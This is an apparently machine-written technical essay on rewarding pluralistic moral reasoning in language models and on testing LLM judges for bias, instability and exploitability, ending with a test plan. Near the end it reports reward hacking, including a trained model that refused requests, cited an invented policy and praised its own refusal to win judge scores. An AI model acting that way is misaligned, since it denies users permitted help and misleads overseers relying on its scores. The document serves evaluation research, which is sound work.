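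OvertonBench is a more independent test. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues built it for *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025) by asking 1,208 Americans to each write their opinions on three of 60 questions and vote on other people's statements. They grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as holding one view. An answer covers a view if the people who hold that view give the answer an average rating of at least 4 out of 5 for how well it represents their perspective. Eight leading models covered 35–41% of views on average, and even the best answers from all eight together covered only 69%.

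Fu and colleagues used an automated version of this benchmark. Their best trained model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 0.428, up from 0.337 with prompting alone. It no longer led GPT-5.4, which scored 0.441.

They also changed the question put to the judge. The original question was whether a person would feel that the whole answer represents their view, which tends to favour answers that take one side. The new question is whether the answer contains at least one clear perspective that matches the person's view. This is fairer to answers with several perspectives, but easier to satisfy with a brief mention. Someone who believes in equal claims might find a sentence about coin tosses in an essay and still think that the essay never argued for her view.

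A model can earn the full coverage reward with very little reasoning. The sentence "Each patient deserves the same chance" can earn full credit for its view, and explaining why or answering an objection earns nothing more. GPT-5.4 gave the trained 8-billion-parameter model's answers an average of 4.73 out of 5 for qualities including depth and factuality, compared with 4.37 for the prompted version, so the trained answers were not obviously shallow. But under stronger training pressure, the coverage reward would provide no incentive to preserve that depth. A developer could count a view as covered only if the case for it passes a check on its facts and reasoning.

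Invented views are a further gap. Wu and Bodhwani recommend measuring validity as well as coverage:

coverage = reference views stated ÷ all reference views

validity = reference views stated ÷ all views stated

An answer that states all three hospital views and three absurd ones has a coverage of 1 and a validity of 0.5. The reward that Fu and colleagues use does not penalise the absurd views if they differ from one another. Adding validity to the reward would discourage false balance, but it would also penalise a sound view missing from the list.

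### Who writes the list of views

Fu and colleagues took their reference perspectives from ValuePrism, a dataset in which a language model wrote the perspectives and people reviewed them. About half of the situations they processed contained duplicate perspectives, so they removed these and had another model fill some of the gaps. They acknowledge that the data may still favour the values of majority groups. A reward for covering this list trains a model to express the range of views that other models generated.

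OvertonBench takes its views from people, all of them American, and uses their votes to separate one view from another. It identifies six views on gun control. An answer that covered only two of them, held by 61% and 5% of participants, would score 0.33 if all views counted equally and 0.66 if each counted in proportion to its supporters. Equal weights protect small minorities, but they give whoever divides up the views a lot of influence. If a developer splits "save the most years" into "save the most years" and "save the most healthy years", that side of the hospital dilemma grows from a third of the list to half of it without any change in people's opinions.

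Different groups may also need different lists. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed work up to October 2026 and found four eligible studies of this kind of coverage, none of which used a particular country or subgroup as its reference.

### Why a model can't simply count the views

A verifier that could count the distinct views in an answer would not need a list. Nie and colleagues tested this ability with PERSPECTRA. They took short arguments from the debating site Kialo, had GPT-4o expand each one in the style of Reddit comments, and joined several expansions into a paragraph. Some expansions in a paragraph could come from the same argument.

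The best of 12 models counted the opinions correctly 36.2% of the time, compared with 44.0% for people. On the 47 paragraphs that every model got wrong, 71.5% of the models' answers were too high and 24.6% were too low. In one case, eight passages expressed only four opinions, and four of the passages made the same point, that pressure to conform at school harms students' mental health. If a model like these supplied the reward, the easiest way to get a higher one would be to rephrase a view.

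The models tested are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may count better. But people also found the task hard, and their average error was about one opinion, no smaller than the best models' error. This suggests that the boundaries between opinions are partly a matter of convention. For example, whether "trophy hunting funds conservation" and "trophy hunting benefits local communities" are one view or two depends on how finely someone divides the debate.

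Models did much better when they had a list of opinions to choose from. The best model matched an expanded argument to its original opinion 85.4% of the time, compared with 90.6% for people, and correctly identified the argument's side of the debate 95.0% of the time. A coverage verifier should therefore match answers to a published list, even though choosing the list raises problems. The verifier would still need testing on essays that make concessions, because every model misjudged the overall stance of 34 mixed passages, 20 of which began by conceding a point to the other side.

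### Rewarding a group of different answers

A reward can also encourage variety across separate answers, so that each one argues for a single view in depth. Li and colleagues use a classifier to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, then multiply each answer's quality by its distinctness:

reward = quality × share of the other answers that differ in meaning

If two of four jokes about programming rely on the same pun, each of those two differs from only two of the other three, so its quality score is multiplied by 2/3. The other two jokes keep their full scores. With this reward, the small Llama model that had lost much of its variety under ordinary GRPO produced 5.49 distinct responses per prompt, slightly more than before training. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 55.2%, about six points higher than with ordinary GRPO.

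The results depend heavily on how the method measures difference. When Li and colleagues rewarded unusual sequences of words in mathematics, the model learned to switch languages or comment on how hard the problem was. The meaning classifier worked better, but on a moral question a developer would have to decide what counts as different. For example, two essays might both favour the coin, one because the patients have equal claims and the other because survival estimates are unreliable, and the developer would have to decide whether to treat them as the same answer.

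Suppose the classifier compares only conclusions, and good essays for either side score 0.9. If most of the sampled essays favour the younger patient, each essay for the coin is more distinct, so it gets a higher reward. This advantage disappears when the two sides are equally common, so training pulls the model towards an even split. A biased judge also does less harm than usual. If it scores essays for one side 0.71 and essays for the other 0.70, the rewards balance when the model argues for the favoured side about 50.4% of the time.

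The same arithmetic also rewards bad answers for being rare. If seven good essays favour the younger patient and one poor essay, with a quality score of 0.2, favours the coin, the good essays each get 0.9 × 1/7, or 0.13, and the poor one gets 0.2. On a settled question, where essays for the truth score 0.9 and essays for a myth score 0.2, the two kinds of essay earn equal rewards when the model argues for the myth about 18% of the time. A minimum quality score would prevent this. DivPO, an earlier method that Li and colleagues used for comparison, chooses the most distinctive answer only from the high-quality ones.

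Other methods score the group of answers as a whole. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) notes that the average distance between answers can be high even when they form only two tight clusters. It instead uses the determinant of a similarity matrix, which is zero if any two answers are identical. This suits brainstorming, but on a question with only two defensible conclusions it could push a model to invent more. *Poly-EPO* (2026) gives every answer in a set the same reward, so a poor essay can earn a high reward by being in a good set. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) has the model list several answers in one response and counts how many are in a set of correct answers, which someone again has to supply. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) compares answers in pairs instead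 of scoring each in isolation. In role-playing tasks, its responses formed 30% more clusters of meaning on average.

Variety across samples has a drawback, because most people ask a question only once. A user who receives a persuasive essay in favor of the younger patient doesn't see that the next user received an equally good one in favor of flipping a coin. Each essay would still have to acknowledge the other side, unless the application showed the user both essays.

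### Training one view and disclosing it

A developer could instead train a model to reason from one perspective and tell users which one it is. The developer then doesn't need to list every reasonable view. The verifier can also apply stricter criteria, because it can check whether a utilitarian essay accounts for the effects on everyone without comparing it with a Kantian one.

People may even feel better represented by a model that openly shares their view than by one that only mentions it in a sentence. Covering more views also doesn't guarantee that an answer looks neutral. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models with higher coverage tended to be the ones that raters in another study saw as more politically slanted (a correlation of −0.41), though with only seven models this could easily be chance.

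Disclosure works less well when one assistant dominates and users have no real choice of model. The label also disappears when someone pastes the answer into an email, and it may be incomplete, because reward models inherit values that their developers never chose. A user who knows that an answer is utilitarian still doesn't know the best objection to it.

None of these experiments compares disclosure with coverage, so the choice depends mostly on who will use the model. A religious charity's chatbot can reasonably argue from the charity's faith if it discloses this in its answers. A general assistant serves many people who never chose its perspective, so it should be able to argue well from several perspectives. Its developer should also publish the list of views used in training so that users can check whether their own was left out.

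## Testing whether the verifier can be trusted

Developers usually decide whether to trust a judge by checking how often its ratings match people's. Several people rate each item, and developers treat the most common rating as correct and choose the judge that matches it most often. This method assumes that each item has one correct rating, which may not be true for open-ended questions.

### When more than one rating is reasonable

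*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies items for which more than one rating is reasonable. This "rating indeterminacy" differs from ordinary disagreement because a single careful rater can find two ratings reasonable. The instructions may omit context or leave a word like "toxic" too vague. Most rating tasks still make raters pick one option (forced choice). The alternative is to ask each rater for every option they consider reasonable (a response set).

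Suppose ten people read the good essay for giving the hospital bed to the younger patient (A) and the good essay for tossing a coin (B), and say which is better reasoned. Eight think either answer is reasonable, one accepts only A and one accepts only B. When they have to choose, the eight pick the essay whose conclusion they prefer, six for A and two for B, so the total is seven to three. With a second pair of essays, seven people accept only A and three accept only B, so the total is again seven to three.

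| Ten raters | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A / choose B | 7 / 3 | 7 / 3 |
| Accept A | 9 | 7 |
| Accept B | 9 | 3 |

Forced choice gives the same result for both pairs and hides the fact that nearly everyone accepts both answers for the first one.

This can change which judge looks best. On the first pair, judge X always picks A and accepts nothing else. Judge Y accepts both answers every time and, when it must choose, picks A in 40% of attempts. A developer could compare the judges with the ten people in several ways:

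| Measure | Judge X | Judge Y | Better judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the majority's choice (A) | Yes | Mostly no | X |
| Distance from the 70% who chose A | 30 points | 30 points | Tie |
| Squared error on the response sets | 0.82 | 0.02 | Y |

The last measure compares the share of the judge's ratings that accept each option with the share of people's ratings that do, and adds up the squared differences. For X that is (1 − 0.9)² + (0 − 0.9)², and for Y it is (1 − 0.9)² + (1 − 0.9)². Common statistics such as Cohen's kappa belong with the first row because they use a single label for each item. A developer who relied on them would choose X, the judge that always picks A.

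A rater's response set is all the ratings the rater considers reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues prove that it can't be worked out from forced choices unless the task tells raters what to do when several ratings seem reasonable, so hiring more raters would not help. The simplest fix is to add an option such as "either" and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are defensible.

### How often the usual method picks a worse judge

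In the final version of the paper, Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. In the worst case, the judge chosen using forced-choice ratings performed 31% worse than the one chosen using response sets.

The human datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers simulated the missing response sets. For each task, they assumed a probability that someone who chose the negative rating, such as "not toxic", would also have accepted the positive one. For the judges, they measured this probability directly by asking in both formats. On the fluency of summaries, it ranged from 0.10 to 0.53, so the judges resolved unclear cases very differently. The researchers then picked the best judge by each agreement measure and tested how well each one filtered content and estimated how common a property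 is.

Forced choice often ranked judges wrongly, but not always. In an earlier version of the study with eight judges, it put Claude 3.5 Sonnet first on toxicity and Mistral Small seventh. With the simulated response sets, Mistral Small was best, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's. On one test of whether a sentence follows from another, the same judge came first under both methods. Comparing the whole distribution of forced choices, instead of the majority label, worked nearly as well as response sets until the assumed probability reached about 0.2 to 0.3.

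The human response sets were simulated, so the 31% is a worst case under assumed behaviour and doesn't measure how often developers choose badly in practice. But the error only requires that judges and people resolve unclear cases differently, which the variation among judges makes likely. Developers who already have forced-choice data can ask raters to answer a small extra sample in both formats, which recovered most of the benefit in these experiments.

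Response sets only work with a short list of options, so they can't validate a score from 0 to 100. They also take more effort, and a bored rater may tick every option. For an essay, it seems best to ask about separate criteria, such as whether the essay answers the main objection, and to offer "yes", "no" and "either is reasonable" as the options.

### Unstable and bunched scores

A judge may also give different verdicts on the same answer when run repeatedly. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025), 12 judges rated answers to 5,000 prompts ten times each. Even the most consistent judges gave their most common score only 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40–50% of the time. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge on MT-Bench, a set of conversations for comparing chatbots, reached the same verdict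 in all three runs in 61.3% of cases.

The scores were also poorly calibrated. On a ten-point scale, preferred answers often got more than 8, but two of the stronger judges gave the rejected answers an average of 7 to 8. Ties were therefore frequent. On a five-point scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored the preferred answer higher in 50.1% of pairs and tied the two in 42.5%. On a ten-point scale, it still tied them in 27%.

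This is bad for training, because GRPO enlarges whatever small differences remain between the scores in a group. It also affects simpler methods that keep the best of several attempts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) rescored eight versions of each of 39 tables three times. The same version or versions scored highest every time for only 41% of the tables.

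Girrbach and colleagues' remedy is to use a probability-weighted average, as the judge trained on rated critiques does. This gives stable scores and far fewer ties. Together with a related method that uses the probability of a "yes", it raised average accuracy on pairs by up to five percentage points.

A judge can be consistent without being accurate. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a judge's preference for whichever answer came first can remain even after averaging over repeated trials. The same judge was consistent in 86% of repeated verdicts, while different judges agreed with each other on 76% of items. A developer who measures only a judge's consistency with itself will miss the error that comes from the choice of judge.

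### Swapping the conclusion

The conclusion-swap test addresses the bias that matters most here. *BiasScope* (2026) lists as a known fault of LLM judges a tendency to reward a correct conclusion and overlook fallacies in the reasoning. On a disputed question, the judge would treat its own conclusion as the correct one. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) reports that models could not reliably tell arguments that researchers had designed to be strong from ones designed to be weak, and that most models' ratings of the same opposing arguments varied widely.

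Finding no significant gap between two sides, as with MoReBench's 30 dilemmas, is weak evidence of fairness because a small or noisy test will often miss a real gap. In equivalence testing, the researcher instead sets a margin, the smallest gap that would matter, and assumes that the true gap is at least that large until the data show otherwise. The usual procedure, two one-sided tests, checks both directions and requires the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap to lie within the margin. According to *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests*, this is the most common method for showing that two formulations of a drug are equivalent.

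The margin needs a justification. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain on a 100-millimetre scale, where patients start to feel "slightly better" after a change of 9 millimetres. In machine translation, *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used a margin of 3 points out of 100, about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores. Developers should also fix the margin before they see any results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) points out that a margin taken from the data afterwards can only show which larger effects are unlikely, and this does not establish equivalence.

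A judge that passes has no large average preference on the topics tested. It may still be unable to tell good reasoning from bad, so developers also need to test it with planted errors. Scoring each criterion separately helps locate problems. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) uses "halo" for sub-scores that rise and fall together more than the work can explain. If an essay arguing for the coin loses marks for correct arithmetic, the judge's bias against the conclusion has probably affected its other scores.

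### Changing the order and the wording

When a judge compares two essays, developers can present each pair in both orders. This reveals a preference for the first or second position but not for a particular conclusion, since a judge that picks the essay with its preferred conclusion both times looks consistent.

Human raters should also be checked for order effects. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges of debates were right 63% of the time when the side with the true answer spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In debates where the researchers had planted no bias, the figures were 75% and 32%. Human labels collected in only one order could therefore make a fair verifier look biased, or hide a bias that it shares with the raters.

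Paraphrasing an essay and scoring it again shows whether the score depends on particular words or a recognisable style. The main difficulty is keeping the argument intact. If a rewrite turns "probably" into "certainly", the claim has changed and a good judge should respond to that. The judge's instructions should be paraphrased too, since *The Coin Flip Judge?* found that a different prompt template in effect creates a different evaluator. The test can't detect a judge's reliance on cues that paraphrasing preserves, such as an essay's length or its conclusion.

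### Comparing the judge with experts and other judges

A verifier can't be expected to agree with experts more than they agree with one another. *AltRA-Test* (2026) builds on this by adding the verifier to a panel of people and measuring whether agreement falls by more than a set margin. In one variant, researchers run the test separately within each group of annotators. For the hospital dilemma, the groups could be people who favour the younger patient and people who favour the coin. A verifier whose judgments match the first group's should then fail in the second. Adding groups makes the test harder to pass, because even a good verifier has more chances to fail in one of them.

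*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) sets the margin as a fraction, such as 0.5 or 0.8, of the natural variation among the human annotators. This is realistic, but careless annotators vary more, which makes the test easier to pass. It would be better to measure the disagreement that remains after experts have corrected their misreadings, as the people who rated critiques did.

The choice of human raters matters at least as much as the statistics. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) checked a judge of argument quality against 288 online participants, and the judge agreed with the majority 72.0% of the time. All the arguments were about banning single-use plastics, so the result supports using that judge on that topic. But majority agreement again treats each comparison as having one right answer, and a judge could score well by favoring arguments that match the participants' views on plastic.

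It is cheaper to compare the verifier with judges from other model families. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three to find credit that a weak verifier had given wrongly. Any disagreement between the panel and the verifier needs investigating, but judges that all agree with the verifier may share its weakness, because models learn from much of the same text. For example, three judges that all favor saving the most years of life would confirm one another's scores.

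### Withholding an answer key

Developers can also train a model on problems that have an answer key, using only the verifier to set the reward and the key to track how many answers are correct. Kenton and colleagues did this with mathematics in their debate experiment. This method is the only test here that shows directly whether a rising reward reflects better answers. But mathematics gives a judge little opportunity to favour a moral view, so a verifier that passes could still be biased on the hospital dilemma.

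A closer substitute would state the values in the question. If the doctors must save the most expected years of life, the dilemma has a correct answer. In the original case, the younger patient gets the bed. But if that patient's chance of survival were only 10%, the bed would save 5 years on average, compared with 9 for the older patient, so the older patient should get it. A verifier that still rewards essays for the younger patient is applying its own preference instead of the stated rule. This tests whether the verifier can reason within a perspective, but the conclusion swap is still needed to test whether it is fair between perspectives.

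### Why a fixed test set is not enough

Suppose a verifier wrongly gives full marks to one in every thousand answers. A test on 500 answers has about a 61% chance of containing no such errors. A training run that samples five million answers would include about 5,000. Because these answers get a high reward, the model then produces more like them, and an error that was rare in testing can become its usual behaviour.

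In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical rubrics. Every 20 steps, the judge used in training and a stronger model that costs 20 times as much both graded its answers to a separate set of medical questions. Both scores rose at first. Around step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak.

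The shape of the curves is more informative than the gap between them. A judge that is always 10 points too generous would shift its whole curve upwards, but this constant error couldn't make one curve fall while the other rises. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge could in principle have become less accurate as the answers changed. They also found that the model's answers had become more uniform and template-like, which supports their explanation.

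Their remedy is to leave out a random 30–50% of the rubric's criteria at each step, so that no shortcut earns credit every time. This raised the stronger judge's scores late in training by up to 7 points on science questions. Scores still fell by more than 16 points from their peak, so the method mostly delayed the decline.

A judge's score on a fixed test may not predict whether it will stay reliable when models are trained against it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained several judges to imitate GPT-OSS-120B, which served as the gold standard. On a test set, a judge that scored answers directly using rubrics had an agreement score of 89.7 out of 100 with the gold standard, and a judge that reasoned before scoring had 89.3. Models trained against the first judge soon learned to exploit it, and their gold-standard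 scores fell, while the scores of models trained against the second kept rising.

When the researchers read the answers, they found that one of the apparently successful models had learned to refuse the user's request, cite an invented policy that forbade it, and add a favourable assessment of its own refusal. It did this in all of the more than 100 examples they inspected, despite warnings in the gold-standard judge's prompt. The failure was obvious from reading a few answers, but a second judge and benchmark did not detect it either. The same model won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on ArenaHard, where GPT-4.1 compared answers in pairs.

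### A test plan

A developer building a verifier for moral essays might run the following tests before training. The sizes and pass marks are starting points and assume scores between 0 and 1.

| Test | Material | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat scoring | 200 essays, ten scores each | Scores of one essay vary less than half as much as scores across essays |
| Conclusion swap | 400 pairs of strong essays on 40 dilemmas | 90% interval for the average gap lies within ±0.02 |
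| Planted errors | The same kind of error in both essays of 200 pairs | At least 95% of scores fall, by similar amounts on both sides |
| Rewording | 200 essays, three rewrites each | 90% interval for the average change lies within ±0.02 |
| Expert panel | 100 essays, five experts from each side, response sets for each criterion | The verifier can replace an expert in either group without lowering agreement beyond the margin |
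| Stated values | 500 problems with a withheld key | Accuracy does not fall while the reward rises in a trial run |

If the verifier compares essays, it should also see every pair in both orders.

The margin of 0.02 assumes that scores for good essays on the same side have a standard deviation of about 0.10. In a group split evenly between the two sides, a gap of 0.02 between their average scores would then explain about 1% of the variance. If scores within each side varied less, the margin would have to shrink in proportion.

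The number of pairs follows from the margin. Suppose the gaps within matched pairs have a standard deviation of 0.12. For a 90% chance of passing a verifier with no bias at all, the developer needs about

pairs = (1.645 + 1.645)² × 0.12² ÷ 0.02² ≈ 390

With 400 pairs, the confidence interval extends about 0.01 on either side of the measured average gap, so the verifier passes if that gap is smaller than 0.01. A verifier with a true gap of exactly 0.01 would pass about half the time.

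Before anyone sees the scores, supporters of both conclusions should agree that the essays in a pair are equally strong. The developer must also label the sides consistently in advance, perhaps as "better total outcome" and "equal treatment". Otherwise, opposite biases in different dilemmas can cancel out, as they could in MoReBench's test. For strategic questions, such as which research programme to fund, the developer could use a separate set of 40 dilemmas and label the sides "act now" and "wait".

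Even with consistent labels, the verifier can have biases specific to one dilemma, so the developer should compare the averages for each of the 40 dilemmas. With ten pairs per dilemma, these averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.04 by chance alone. A much larger spread would mean that the verifier favors one side in particular dilemmas, even if its overall average is zero. The developer should also calculate the confidence interval from these 40 averages, because pairs about the same dilemma are not independent.

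During training, the developer should have the model write new essays arguing each side and repeat the swap on them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* puts the smallest reliably detectable effect at 2.8 times the standard error. By that rule, a hundred pairs at each checkpoint would usually be enough to detect a gap of about 0.034. The full test can wait until the stronger judge's scores level off or someone updates the verifier. Comparing scores would not show whether training on the reward had already left the model unable to write a good essay for one side.

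People should also read 50 of the highest-scoring essays at each checkpoint. If a trick appears in a tenth of such essays, they have a better than 99% chance of seeing it at least once.

A verifier can pass every test and still have a small bias, and *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* warns that effects below the margin may build up when the output of one round feeds the next. The developer can watch for this by asking the model each of the 40 questions many times without naming a side. If the model's recommendations for "better total outcome" rise from 55% to 75% during training, the developer should check which arguments changed and whether the verifier had a good reason to reward them.
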